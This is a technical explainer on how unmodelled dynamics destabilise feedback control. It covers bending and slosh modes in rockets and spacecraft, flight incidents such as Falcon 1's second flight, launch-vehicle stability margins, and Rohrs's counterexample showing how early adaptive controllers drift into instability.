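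A bending wave also takes time to travel from the motor to the sensor. Spector and Flashner find that when the sensor is at the far end of the beam, this delay adds about 180° of lag at the first flexible frequency, and more above it. Cancelling the delay exactly would require a controller that anticipates the motion. They conclude that a loop with only an end-mounted sensor can't realistically have a bandwidth beyond the first flexible mode.

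Another approach is to combine sensor readings so that the troublesome mode cancels. Averaging the positions of A and B, for instance, gives the same signal as a sensor at the midpoint. *Vibration Control of Flexible Beams* (Weng, 2002) applies this idea to beams, either by averaging readings from several sensors or by using two separated actuators that exert equal forces. The spacing determines which wavelengths cancel, and averaging weakens a broad range of unwanted modes without harming the phase.

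### Why a distant mode can still matter

The flexible mode in the example is ten times faster than the motion the designer wanted to control. The rigid model gives a loop gain of only 0.14 at 10 radians per second, but resonance multiplies the response by 1/(2ζ), which is 50 at 1 per cent damping, so the true gain is about 7. With the sensor on B, the phase is also wrong for stability.

Gevarter's formula shows how far apart the frequencies need to be. For a mode with p = −1, the requirement is roughly

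ζ > ζ_r ω_r/ω,

where ω_r and ζ_r are the frequency and damping ratio of the controlled rigid motion. A flexible mode at 10 radians per second needs about 7 per cent damping here, and one at 100 radians per second needs about 0.7 per cent. With 1 per cent damping, the flexible frequency has to be about 70 times the rigid one. A designer who thinks a factor of ten is generous is relying on damping that the structure may not have.

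Lowering the gain can stabilise the loop, but it makes the rigid response much slower and less damped. Cutting both gains by a factor of seven brings the loop to the edge of stability, with the rigid response at 0.38 radians per second and a damping ratio of only 0.27. To keep the original damping ratio of 0.71, the designer would have to slow the response to 0.14 radians per second. A filter that acts only near the flexible frequency degrades the response much less, if the designer knows that frequency.

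Most structures have many modes, but the highest are often harmless. Gevarter notes that the effect of rate feedback falls as 1/ω, so ordinary structural damping is usually enough to keep these modes stable, unless the actuator and sensor couple more strongly to them. A model can therefore leave out the higher modes, but the frequency above which this is safe depends on the damping and the controller's gain. The small-gain test similarly compares the gain with the size of the model error at every frequency, and can prove some loops stable despite missing modes.

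### Control and observation spillover

In the 1970s, designers of large space structures expected them to have more vibration modes than any onboard computer could handle. Chen (1982) credits the engineer Mark Balas with naming the two effects that link a controller to the modes it leaves out. Balas analysed both effects in papers published in 1978 and described them again in a report for NASA, *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis* (Balas, 1981). The report covers the Satellite Power System, a proposed solar power station in orbit.

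The report divides the structure's motion into modes included in the controller's model and *residual* modes left out of it. Let x_m be the state of the modelled modes and x_r the state of the residual ones. For small motions,

x_m′ = A_m x_m + B_m u,

x_r′ = A_r x_r + B_r u,

y = C_m x_m + C_r x_r.

For each group of modes, the matrix A describes how the group moves by itself, B describes how the commands drive it, and C describes how it appears in the measurements. *Control spillover* is the term B_r u, through which the commands excite the residual modes. *Observation spillover* is the term C_r x_r, the residual modes' contribution to the measurements.

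In this model, the loop can destabilise a residual mode only if both kinds of spillover are present. If C_r is zero, the commands may shake the residual modes, but the controller doesn't sense their motion, and each mode keeps its own frequency and damping. This is the case when the sensor is at the midpoint of the spring. If B_r is zero, the residual vibration reaches the controller like outside noise, and the commands can't make it grow. If neither is zero, the vibration and the commands affect each other, so the residual mode is part of a feedback loop that wasn't included in the design.

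Many controllers run a model of the plant to estimate its state. At each step the computer compares the predicted measurement with the real one and uses the difference to correct its estimate. A residual vibration also contributes to this difference, but the computer can only attribute it to the modelled modes. The correction is then wrong, and so is the command calculated from it.

Adding modes to the model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In theory a continuous structure has infinitely many modes, and even a model with all the low-frequency modes of the Satellite Power System would have exceeded the capacity of its computer. Balas adds that the modelled frequencies and shapes may also be inaccurate, because engineers knew little about how large structures behave in weightlessness.

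### Delay and sampling

A larger model can also slow the controller. Balas describes a trade-off in which tracking more modes delays the computer's commands, eventually so much that they increase a vibration they should reduce. Computers have become far faster since 1981, but any delay still makes a command late by some fraction of the vibration's cycle.

In the two-mass example with the sensor on A, a pure delay of 0.15 seconds, about a quarter of the flexible mode's cycle, is enough to make that mode unstable. The rigid model would tolerate a delay of 0.74 seconds because the designed motion is much slower. A safe sensor position therefore protects the loop only while the total lag is small.

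With the sensor on B, a delay of about 0.15 to 0.45 seconds instead stabilises the loop, because a push that arrives half a cycle late has the opposite sign. Gevarter notes that extra lag can destabilise a stable mode or stabilise an unstable one. A designer can use lag to stabilise a mode, but only after measuring the mode's frequency accurately enough to predict the lag's effect.

Real actuators and sensors are slow to respond even without a computer in the loop. Goh (1983) studied this for direct velocity feedback, in which each command is proportional to a measured velocity. Because the devices have limited bandwidth, a controller meant for the low-frequency modes can destabilise modes at intermediate and high frequencies.

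A digital controller also adds delay. It reads the sensors at intervals and usually holds each command until the next one is ready, which acts like an average delay of half an interval. If the calculation takes a full interval, the total delay is one and a half intervals. With readings every 0.12 seconds, that is about 0.18 seconds, enough to destabilise the loop with the sensor on A.

The other effect is *aliasing*, in which widely spaced readings make a fast oscillation look slow. A reading every 0.6 seconds should be enough to track a rigid motion with a period of 6.3 seconds, but the flexible mode has a period of 0.63 seconds, so each reading catches it at almost the same point in its cycle. The readings then show a slow oscillation at 0.47 radians per second, well within the controller's bandwidth. The vibration has to be removed before sampling, because a filter applied afterwards can't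 separate this false oscillation from a real one.

### Aircraft and rockets

In flight, the air is also part of the loop. When a wing or body bends, the angle at which it meets the airflow changes along its length, which changes the forces bending it. The speed of bending also affects these forces, because each part's motion changes the airflow it meets. The forces can damp a vibration or amplify it, and in *flutter* they amplify it even without a controller.

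An autopilot adds a second feedback path between the aircraft's vibration and the forces on its structure. A gyroscope or accelerometer picks up the vibration along with the aircraft's real motion, and the flight computer moves a control surface in response. The moving surface changes the lift, and its mass also jerks the structure. Both effects change the vibration, which the sensor then picks up again. Engineers call this interaction of air, control system and elastic structure *aeroservoelastic coupling*. The aerodynamic forces depend on airspeed and air density, so a loop that is stable at one speed and altitude can be unstable at another.

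The sensor's position matters here as much as it does with two masses. In large, fast, flexible aircraft, it affects both stability and performance (Al-Shehabi, 2001). According to Gevarter, the problem became major with very flexible missiles such as the Atlas.

Mooij and Gransden (2016), in *The Impact of Aeroelastic Effects on the Controllability of Conventional Launch Vehicles*, calculate how flexing affects the control of PacAstro, a small two-stage rocket that never flew. They modelled the rocket as a flexible beam at 63 seconds after launch, when airflow pressure was highest. They tuned a simple controller on a rigid model of the rocket, steered by a swivelling engine, and got a response at 4.9 radians per second with a damping ratio of 0.75. The first bending mode was at 42.4 radians per second, almost nine times the frequency of that response.

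They first assumed perfect measurements of the rigid motion. Bending could still enter the loop because it changes the direction of the thrust and the aerodynamic forces. With no structural damping, the first bending mode was very slightly unstable, with a damping ratio of −0.07 per cent, and no choice of the controller's two gains stabilised it. With 1.5 per cent structural damping, a standard assumption in the industry, the mode was stable and hardly affected the response.

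The result changed when Mooij and Gransden moved the gyroscopes to a realistic position, 9.5 metres ahead of the centre of mass, and included the rocket's bending in the gyroscope readings. After a command to turn by 2°, the pitch angle still appeared to settle, but the engine swung violently from side to side, which a plot of pitch alone would not have shown. They judge that the rocket would most likely break up.

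The engine can also reverse a sign. The inertia of the swivelling engine pushes the tail in the opposite direction to the thrust, an effect known as *tail-wags-dog*, and this force grows as the engine swivels faster. On this rocket the two forces cancel at around 50 radians per second, not far above the first bending mode. Above that frequency the inertial force is larger, so the same command has the opposite effect on a vibration.

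### How bending differs from slosh

Slosh frequencies are usually much closer to the controller's bandwidth. In the Mooij and Gransden model, the two slosh modes are at 7.0 and 7.5 radians per second, about one and a half times the frequency of the controlled motion. A filter that suppressed them would also delay the commands that steer the rocket. The first bending mode is easier to filter because its frequency is higher, although that frequency rises from 37.6 radians per second at 35 seconds to 77.9 at 126 seconds as the propellant burns.

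Moving a gyroscope can fix a bending problem but not a slosh problem, because every gyroscope on a rigid body measures the same rotation. For slosh, the position of the tank matters instead. Baffles can raise the damping of slosh about a hundredfold, while a structure generally has only the one or two per cent of damping that its materials and joints provide.

A real rocket bends while the liquid in its tanks sloshes. When Mooij and Gransden added slosh to the model with forward gyroscopes, the pitch angle diverged, even with the same gains that had seemed to keep the rigid rocket comfortably stable. The exact behaviour is uncertain because they represented the liquid crudely, by softening the parts of the beam that held partly filled tanks.

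## What has happened in flight, and how do engineers prevent it?

Falcon 1 was SpaceX's first rocket, a small two-stage vehicle. Its second flight, in March 2007, reached space but not orbit, because liquid oxygen sloshing in the second stage interacted with the engine steering.

### The second flight of Falcon 1

SpaceX launched the rocket from Omelek Island in the Pacific with a dummy satellite aboard. When the first-stage engine shut down, it pushed the rocket sideways harder than expected, because nobody had measured how the engine behaved while shutting down in flight. In an account published by Spaceflight Now eight days later, SpaceX founder Elon Musk said the first stage was turning at about 2.5° per second, against an expected maximum of 0.5°. As the stages separated, the first stage struck the second stage's engine nozzle. The nozzle showed no damage, but the second stage then had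 to turn hard to get back on course.

The knock and the turn set the liquid oxygen moving. About 90 seconds into the second-stage burn, according to Ottander and colleagues, the stage began to oscillate in pitch and yaw. The oscillation grew into a corkscrewing motion. *Use of Higher Fidelity Slosh Models to Reduce Conservatism in Launch Vehicle* (Hall, 2015), a set of slides by a NASA contractor, reports that this motion also twisted the stage about its long axis, too strongly for the small roll-control thrusters to counter. The spinning stage flung its propellant outwards, away from the engine inlet, and the engine ran dry about seven and a half minutes after liftoff.

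That was 91 seconds too early, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX lays out its to-do list before next Falcon 1 launch*. The stage was high enough for orbit, at 289 km, but was moving at only 5.1 km per second and needed 7.5. The missing 91 seconds would have added almost a third of the required speed, because a stage accelerates fastest at the end of its burn, when it is nearly empty and therefore light.

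SpaceX (2007) listed eight anomalies in its flight review and blamed only the oscillation for the failure to reach orbit. The company judged that the rocket had ample performance margin before it partly lost control. Even afterwards, the stage kept heading for its intended orbit, corkscrewing around the planned path. So by SpaceX's account, the oscillation would not have ended the flight if the roll had not cut off the propellant.

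SpaceX's slosh simulations had indicated that the autopilot would damp the liquid's motion and that the risk was low, so the second-stage tanks had no baffles (Fogel, Mishra and Burlion, 2024, *Nanosatellite Design Considerations for a Mission to Explore the Propellant Sloshing Problem*). The simulations did not include the nozzle strike or the hard turn that followed.

This explains where the first large wave came from, but not why it grew. A larger disturbance can't by itself destabilise a linear loop. The loop may already have been slightly unstable, and the simulated waves may have started too small for anyone to notice their growth. (A wave that doubles every 30 seconds takes 100 seconds to grow tenfold.) Or the loop may have been stable for small waves and unstable for large ones, like the short pendulum on the Langley rig. It isn't clear from the published accounts which it was.

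Hall suspects that SpaceX relied on simulated flights, which test only the disturbances that someone puts into them. A linear stability calculation would reveal a slowly growing mode no matter how small the wave was, but it could miss an instability that appears only in large waves.

Musk planned to add baffles and change the control logic, and thought either alone would have been enough. He pointed out that another rocket, the Atlas-Centaur, flew without baffles in its tank.

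### A late change to Saturn's autopilot

Hall's slides describe one other notable slosh instability in a launch vehicle, in 1961 on SA-1, the first flight of NASA's Saturn I rocket. Engineers had changed the control system at the last minute because of late test data, and the change added lag at the slosh frequencies. They did not check the new design as rigorously as the original.

Once the liquid had fallen below the lowest baffle, nothing in the tank resisted its motion. The side-to-side slosh grew, then turned into a swirl around the tank, and the engines cut off early. Engineers later added more baffles to address the problem.

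### A filter that made slosh harder to control

NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory launched in February 2010 with a total mass of 2,974 kg, of which 1,409 kg was propellant. *The Effects of Propellant Slosh Dynamics on the Solar Dynamics Observatory*, by Mason and Starin, describes how slosh interrupted the spacecraft's climb to its final orbit. The first long burn of the main engine went as planned. The second began with 20 seconds on small thrusters to settle the propellant. Seventeen seconds after the main engine took over, the spacecraft's calculated angular momentum passed a safety limit, and the onboard software aborted the burn.

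The engineers had modelled the liquid as a pendulum in tanks 40 per cent full, the level at which they expected the worst shift in the centre of mass. At that level, a device inside each tank damped the slosh strongly. On the day of the abort the tanks were 81 per cent full, and the device provided little damping. The liquid sloshed at about 0.85 radians per second, almost exactly the frequency predicted for a tank without the device.

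The controller also had a filter to keep it from exciting flexible parts of the spacecraft, which vibrated at around 6 radians per second. The filter added lag at the much lower slosh frequency, which weakened the controller's response to the liquid. After the abort, the engineers switched the filter off, lengthened the settling burn to four minutes and raised the safety limit by 70 per cent.

Later main-engine burns ran more smoothly, which Mason and Starin attribute partly to the missing filter. But the tanks were also emptier by then and the settling burn was longer, so the filter's effect can't be isolated from the flight data. The oscillation during the aborted burn was dying away rather than growing, with a damping ratio of about 3 per cent. The abort resulted from a slosh disturbance in a loop with too much lag, combined with a tight safety limit.

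### Similar failures with other causes

In a true loop instability, the controller supplies the energy that drives the oscillation. Its commands oscillate at the same frequency as the motion, and opening the loop would cut off that energy. Engineers can seldom do this on a spacecraft in trouble, so investigators have to rely on whatever telemetry survives, and later accounts can make the cause less clear.

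In December 1998, the main engine of NEAR, a NASA spacecraft on its way to the asteroid Eros, shut down within a second of ignition. The spacecraft then tumbled and lost contact with Earth for 27 hours. Fogel and colleagues list slosh as a contributing factor, but the review board's report, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), instead attributes the shutdown to the jolt of ignition, which made the section holding the engine flex against the rest of the spacecraft. The accelerometers measured a sideways acceleration of probably more than 0.15 m/s², above the 0.10 m/s² limit at which the software was set to stop the burn.

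The engineers had not appreciated this bending, so NEAR did have unmodelled dynamics. But the jolt came from the engine's normal start, and feedback did not amplify it. A missing command in the shutdown script then left the spacecraft steering with the wrong thrusters. It used 29 kg of fuel and reached Eros 13 months late. More than 128 simulations failed to reproduce everything that happened after the first 47 minutes, and the board did not fully explain that part.

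Explorer 1, the first American satellite, became unstable in 1958 without any attitude controller. It was a thin cylinder spinning about its long axis, with flexible antennas. A freely spinning body keeps its angular momentum H, while its energy is

E = H²/(2I),

where I is the moment of inertia about the axis of spin. Bending antennas turn some of that energy into heat, so the body drifts towards the axis with the largest I. A uniform cylinder 2 m long and 0.16 m wide has about 105 times as much inertia end over end as about its long axis. It can therefore keep all its angular momentum with less than 1 per cent of the energy, by tumbling, which is what Explorer 1 did. Here internal friction caused the instability, whereas friction usually steadies the slosh and bending modes of a controlled vehicle.

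An ordinary fault can cause the same loss of control as unmodelled dynamics. In February 2025, a small oxygen leak froze a line in the engine-steering system of a Falcon 9 upper stage, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX details Falcon 9 anomaly that temporarily grounded the rocket fleet* (2025). The stage then lost attitude control, which a better model of slosh or bending would not have prevented.

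### Why these cases give no failure rate

Slosh instability may be more common than two notable cases among thousands of launches would suggest. The published cases come mostly from flights that went visibly wrong and whose operators released an account, so the count leaves out oscillations that stayed small and findings that companies kept private.

Dennehy and colleagues found that engineers usually can't tell from flight data how close a vehicle came to slosh instability, because the liquid may not have been disturbed enough to reveal it. They add that a flight without visible slosh does not prove that the vehicle is robust.

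The record is uncertain even for well-studied vehicles. Dennehy and colleagues conclude that no crewed rocket has flown its ascent with negative slosh margins, but Hall quotes a Space Shuttle analysis that found a very slow divergence in all three axes about 440 seconds into the ascent, with marginal stability lasting less than 30 seconds. Failures are also rare partly because engineers have added defences. For example, the uncrewed S-IV stage of Saturn I had low and sometimes negative slosh margins for its hydrogen tank, and engineers added baffles before its successor, the S-IVB, carried people.

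### What each defence requires

Engineers can add friction, reduce the controller's response at the mode's frequency, or time the commands to damp the mode. These methods differ in how much the designer has to know.

| Defence | What the designer must know about the mode | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baffles | The liquid levels at which slosh matters, and the likely wave height | Weight |
| Notch filter | Its frequency, fairly exactly, and the height of its peak | Extra lag below that frequency |
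| Lower bandwidth | The lowest frequency it could have, and the greatest height of its peak | Slower, weaker control |
| Phase shaping | Its frequency, its sign at the sensor and the total lag of the loop | Can add energy to the mode if any of these is wrong |

Baffles have to be close to the surface of the liquid, which moves down the tank as the engine burns, so a tank may need several rings. According to a document that Hall quotes, the damping requirement for the Shuttle's oxygen tank applied only at liquid levels where the sloshing mass exceeded 10 per cent of the vehicle's mass. Engineers on NASA's later Space Launch System looked for a threshold below which they could ignore slosh altogether, but found none they trusted.

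Each ring must also survive the liquid it resists, so designers need a good estimate of the load. Yang, Sansone and colleagues, in *A Generalized Pressure Load Model for Anti-Slosh Baffles at Different Fill Depths*, derive an upper limit for the pressure difference across a submerged ring,

p = √2 ρaη e^(−1.84d/R),

where ρ is the liquid's density, a the acceleration, η the wave height, d the ring's depth below the surface and R the tank's radius. For liquid oxygen at 20 m/s² and a wave of 10 cm, a ring at the surface must bear about 3,200 pascals, roughly the weight of a third of a tonne on each square metre. At a depth of a quarter of the radius, the limit falls to 63 per cent of that.

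The loads measured on submerged rings in a tank 2.84 m across generally stayed below the limit. Older formulas had underestimated the load from small waves. When the liquid surface lies just below a ring, splashes can briefly push the load above the limit. Yang and colleagues consider these splashes less dangerous than the regular push of the slosh, because they are too short and infrequent to build up a resonance.

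### Reducing the gain at a mode

A mode is *gain-stabilised* if the loop gain at its peak is below 1. The phase then doesn't matter, because an oscillation comes back smaller each time it travels round the loop. A designer can do this with a filter that weakens all high frequencies, or with a *notch filter*, which weakens a narrow band around one frequency.

In the two-mass example, with the sensor on B, the loop gain at the flexible mode is about 7. To bring it down to a quarter, a filter must cut it by a factor of 28. This notch does so at 10 radians per second:

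N(s) = (s² + 0.35s + 100)/(s² + 10s + 100).

The notch also adds lag at lower frequencies. At 1.55 radians per second, where the gain of the rigid loop passes through 1, the extra lag of about 9° reduces the phase margin from 66° to 57°, which is a small loss given that the notch stabilises the mode.

The same method adds much more lag when used against slosh. If the notch were centred at one and a half times the frequency where the loop gain passes through 1, it would add about 48° of lag, and slosh is often that close. Filters aimed at higher frequencies can also cause problems at slosh frequencies, as happened on the Solar Dynamics Observatory.

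A notch also has to be at the right frequency. If the real mode in the two-mass example has a frequency 6 per cent lower than the designer thought, its peak gain rises back to about 1. With a larger error, the notch alone no longer guarantees stability, which then depends on the phase.

Some modes don't have a fixed frequency. When a Shuttle was docked to the unfinished International Space Station, play in the docking mechanism made the frequency of a bending mode depend on the size of the vibration. Hall's slides show that the Shuttle's engineers designed a notch filter for this behaviour. A notch that has to cover a range of frequencies must be wider, which adds more lag. On the STS-92 mission, the docking mechanism began to behave linearly once the crew had pressurised the airlock.

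### Shaping the phase, or slowing the loop

The alternative is to let the gain at the mode exceed 1 and time the commands so that they remove energy from it. Engineers call such a mode *phase-stabilised*. The two-mass loop with the sensor on A is an example, since its controller damps the flexible mode. On a rocket, this active damping also reduces the loads on the structure, so cutting the gain at such a mode can increase them.

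The same timing error causes a larger phase error at higher frequencies. A phase error of 45° is an eighth of a cycle, which is 0.08 seconds for a mode at 10 radians per second but only 0.016 seconds at 50. Higher bending modes also have more nodes, which makes the sign of the mode at the sensor harder to predict. Designers therefore tend to phase-stabilise only the lowest bending modes and gain-stabilise the others.

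Lowering the bandwidth requires less knowledge. It reduces the controller's gain at every mode above a certain frequency and leaves more phase margin for filters. But many rockets are aerodynamically unstable, and their autopilots need a minimum gain to keep them pointing forwards, just as the upright pole fell over when its controller's gain was too low. Dennehy and colleagues warn that improving the phase margin for slosh or rigid motion can reduce the margin against aerodynamic forces and bending.

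### Measuring the modes

Engineers calculate bending modes from a structural model and then check them in a *ground vibration test*. They support the vehicle softly, so it can move almost freely, and shake it at a range of frequencies. Sensors along the structure record how far each part moves and in which direction. These measurements give the frequency, damping and shape of each mode, including its sign at the gyroscopes.

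The ground test leaves out the effects of airflow, and engineers can run it with only some of the propellant loads the vehicle will have in flight. For slosh, they combine formulas and computer simulations of the liquid with tests on small tanks. They can measure a mode's frequency in flight when something excites it, but Dennehy and colleagues note that measuring the gain and phase margins of slosh would require deliberate shaking for a very long time.

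### The 6 dB and 30 degree rule

Because some error always remains, the designer also leaves a margin. Control engineers measure gain in decibels, where 6 dB is a factor of 2 and 12 dB a factor of 4. Dennehy and colleagues give the customary margins for launch vehicles:

| Part of the motion | Margin with expected parameters | Margin with parameters varied |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid vehicle | 6 dB and 30° | 3 dB and 20° |
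| Gain-stabilised bending mode | 12 dB | 6 dB |
| Phase-stabilised bending mode | 45° | 30° |

These margins are guidelines, and NASA had no standard of its own for launch-vehicle control when Dennehy and colleagues wrote in 2022. The 30° margin is lower than the usual figure for piloted aircraft. Crewed rockets have met it, but a design that misses one of the margins may still fly if its engineers can justify the exception.

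Since gain and phase can be wrong together, Ottander and colleagues combine the two numbers. At each frequency they calculate

D = √((G/6)² + (φ/30)²),

where G is the loop gain in decibels and φ is how far the lag is from half a cycle, in degrees. D should be at least 1 wherever the slosh or the rigid motion matters, and 0 is the edge of instability. (This scale is different from that of the disk margin defined earlier.) A loop with a gain of −4 dB and a lag 20° short of half a cycle has D = 0.94 and fails, even if it meets the separate limits of 6 dB and 30°.

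A margin is only useful if the calculation includes the mode. The rigid model of the two masses easily meets the rule, but the real loop is unstable when the sensor is on B. The guidelines therefore call for calculations that include all bending and slosh modes, the inertia of the swivelling engine, and the delays of sensors, actuators and computers. Dennehy and colleagues also want slosh included in every standard margin report, because leaving it out can hide the risk from managers.

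If a margin is still too small, engineers can assess what effect the instability would have. Dennehy and colleagues accept that a vehicle may be able to fly through an unstable period if, among other conditions, the period ends before the oscillation can double in amplitude. The general rule for the Space Launch System is not to allow this. Engineers estimate how severe such an oscillation could get by simulating abrupt steering commands of 0.5° to 3° in both directions, or by starting the simulation with the liquid already displaced. A test like this might have exposed Falcon 1's problem even if nobody had foreseen the nozzle strike.

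These simulations can include only the modes engineers know about. Dennehy and colleagues regard stability margins as protection against unforeseen behavior. But a 6 dB margin protects against at most a doubling of the loop gain, and the mode missing from the two-mass model multiplied that gain by 50.

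## Why did early adaptive controllers become unstable?

An aircraft responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, so one set of controller gains rarely suits a whole flight. Adaptive controllers appeal to aircraft designers because they keep adjusting themselves in operation. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. Simulations at MIT in the early 1980s then showed that a small, ordinary omission from the model could invalidate these proofs. An adaptive loop could also run well for many minutes before becoming unstable.

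### A controller that adjusts its own gains

*Model-reference adaptive control* uses a *reference model*, a simple equation for how the designer wants the plant to respond. The computer solves this equation during operation and subtracts the result from the plant's measured output. The difference is the *error*, e, and an update rule changes the controller's gains to reduce it.

Take the plant 2/(s + 1) and the reference model 3/(s + 3). Let y be the plant's output, y_m the model's output, r the reference input (the value an operator asks for) and u the controller's command. Then

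y′ = −y + 2u and y_m′ = −3y_m + 3r.

The controller is u = k_y y + k_r r, with two adjustable gains. If k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5, the loop behaves exactly like the reference model. But the designer doesn't know the plant's numbers in advance, so the controller has to find suitable gains with the rule

k_y′ = −γ e y, k_r′ = −γ e r, where e = y − y_m

and γ sets the speed of adaptation. Each gain changes in proportion to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies. If y is positive and too high, for example, k_y falls, which lowers the command.

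This rule has the same form as gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019, *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*). In simple curve fitting, a wrong parameter affects the error immediately, but in a control loop its effect has to pass through the plant first. If the effect arrives late enough, the rule can change the gain in the wrong direction.

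### What the proofs assumed

Let p and q be the distances of k_y and k_r from their ideal values. The error then obeys

e′ = −3e + 2(p y + q r).

Now define V = e²/2 + (p² + q²)/γ, which combines the error and the distances in one number. Its rate of change is

V′ = −3e² + 2e(p y + q r) − 2e(p y + q r) = −3e².

The last two terms cancel because of the update rule. V can therefore never grow, so the gains stay bounded, and for a bounded reference the error dies away. (The proof does not show that the gains reach their ideal values.)

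The cancellation works because gain errors affect e through a simple first-order lag, which never delays an oscillation by more than 90°. Proofs for more complicated plants relied on a similar limit on phase. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) traced this limit to an assumption that the designer knows the plant's *relative degree* exactly. The relative degree is the highest power of s in the denominator of the plant's formula minus the highest power in the numerator. For a plant like the one above, each unit of relative degree adds 90° of lag at high frequencies.

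The proofs also assumed a known upper limit on the number of state variables. Real plants rarely satisfy either assumption, because actuators, sensors and structures add lag that the model leaves out.

### Rohrs's counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues tried the simplest of these algorithms on the plant

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor is the unmodelled mode. It has a natural frequency of 15.1 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.99, so it has no resonant peak and hardly changes the response to slow commands.

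With fixed gains, the omission would be almost harmless. The closed loop has the characteristic polynomial s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y and, by the Routh test, is stable for every k_y between −17.03 and 0.5. The ideal value of −1 therefore has a gain margin of 17, far more than designers usually require.

Rohrs and colleagues started with k_y = −0.65, k_r = 1.14 and γ = 1, then varied the reference and added disturbances to the measured output.

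| Reference | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seemed to settle, but k_y drifted until the loop became unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | The same, but more slowly |

They chose 16.1 radians per second because the plant's lag at that frequency is exactly half a cycle (180°). An earlier report under the same title by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) gives the lag through the loop at 8 radians per second as 133°. That exceeds the proof's 90° limit, so the proof no longer guarantees stability, but the loop still remained stable in the test.

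The 1983 report concluded that these algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods. The journal version was milder and accepted them where a known stable backup controller or other safeguard could guarantee stable control.

### Why the gains grow

Suppose that a signal w and the error e both oscillate at the same frequency ω₀:

w = b + c sin ω₀t, e = a sin(ω₀t + φ).

The update rule adds up their product over time. Apart from the sign and the factor γ, the change in the gain is

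∫ e w dt = ½ a c t cos φ + terms that stay bounded.

Unless the two oscillations are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart, their product has a nonzero average, and the gain changes steadily for as long as they last. A bounded error can therefore change the gain without limit.

At 16.1 radians per second, this growth reinforces itself. The changing gain multiplies w, so the command contains a growing oscillation at the same frequency. The plant returns it half a cycle late, which increases the error and speeds up the growth. In the first run, the oscillation grew in proportion to time until the gain around this loop passed 1, and then it grew very fast. The controller's gains were still well within the range that would be stable according to a linearised analysis.

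### Slow drift under a disturbance

At other frequencies, the oscillation need not reinforce itself, but k_y can still drift until it reaches a value that would be unstable even if it stopped changing. The run with a constant disturbance d is simple enough to follow by hand. The reference is zero, so the error equals the measured output, z. With γ = 1, the update rule becomes

k_y′ = −z²,

and k_y can only fall. The drift is slow enough for the plant to settle at each stage, at z = d/(1 − 2k_y). For d = 3, these two equations take k_y from −0.65 to −17 in about 800 seconds.

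The controller seems to improve during most of that time, because the measured output falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1 as k_y approaches the edge of stability. An engineer watching only the error would have no reason to intervene.

A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the part of the disturbance left in the output. In this example, a disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours to cause instability, if it lasted that long.

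They also tried a less damped unmodelled mode, 100/(s² + 8s + 100). A disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t then made the loop unstable in about the same time as 0.5 sin 8t had before. With this mode, the loop is unstable for a fixed k_y beyond about −4.4, so the gain had less far to drift.

A bounded disturbance can't destabilise a stable linear loop, but here it determines whether and when the loop becomes unstable. Dydek (2007) notes in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that gain and phase margins therefore do not carry over to adaptive controllers. The margin of 17 applies to one setting of the loop's gains, but the controller changes those gains as it runs.

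### Åström's explanation

In a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström, the co-author of *Feedback Systems*, gave a different explanation. A constant reference reveals only one fact about the plant, its steady response, but the controller is adjusting two gains. In Rohrs's example, every stable pair of gains with

k_r = 0.5 − k_y

makes the output settle at the requested value. The ideal pair lies on this line, and the starting values lie almost on it. The steady error is zero all along the line, so it can't hold the gains in one place, and a disturbance can push them along it until the loop becomes unstable.

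Åström's remedy is to keep changing the reference. A sinusoidal reference shows both the size and the timing of the plant's response, which is enough to determine two gains. Its frequency must be low enough that the omitted dynamics hardly affect the response, and its amplitude must be large enough to outweigh disturbances. If the designer can't choose the reference, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting when the data are uninformative. He compared this to the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

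Rohrs and colleagues agreed that a varying reference helps, but pointed out that the sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second counted as varied enough by the usual measure. They added that even a well-chosen reference may leave the loop with very little tolerance for model error.

### Changing the update rule

Other remedies change the rule itself.

| Remedy | Change to the rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
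| Dead zone | Stop adapting while the error is small | A known limit on the error that disturbances cause |
| Leakage | Add a pull towards zero, −γσk, to each gain k | Bounded disturbances |
| Projection | Stop the gains at preset limits | A known range that contains the ideal gains |

Gaudio and colleagues match each of these to a machine learning practice. A dead zone resembles early stopping, leakage resembles a penalty on large weights, and projection has a direct counterpart, also called projection.

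With leakage of σ = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, k_y stops drifting under the constant disturbance at −2.5, where the pull towards zero balances the disturbance's effect. But leakage also reduces the gain when nothing is wrong. The upright pole described at the beginning falls if its controller's gain is below 0.5. During a long quiet spell the gain could leak below that value, and the controller would have to raise it again while the pole was tipping.

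Unmodelled dynamics are harder to handle than an outside disturbance because their effect grows with the controller's own commands. A designer can't bound that effect without already knowing that the commands stay bounded, which is what the stability proof is supposed to show.

Projection avoids this circularity by limiting the gains regardless of the error. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to prove that every signal stays bounded from any starting state of the plant. They assumed that the controller can measure all the modelled state variables, that the uncertain parameters lie in a known range, and that the omitted dynamics satisfy an inequality on their strength and speed. When they applied the result to time delays, the inequality essentially required the plant to be stable without control.

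In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues studied Rohrs's plant again. They adapted only k_y, kept k_r at 1.5 and did not let k_y go beyond −16.7. Under the reference that had destabilised Rohrs's loop, k_y reached the limit after about 23 minutes and stayed there, with all signals bounded. When they removed the limit, the loop became unstable.

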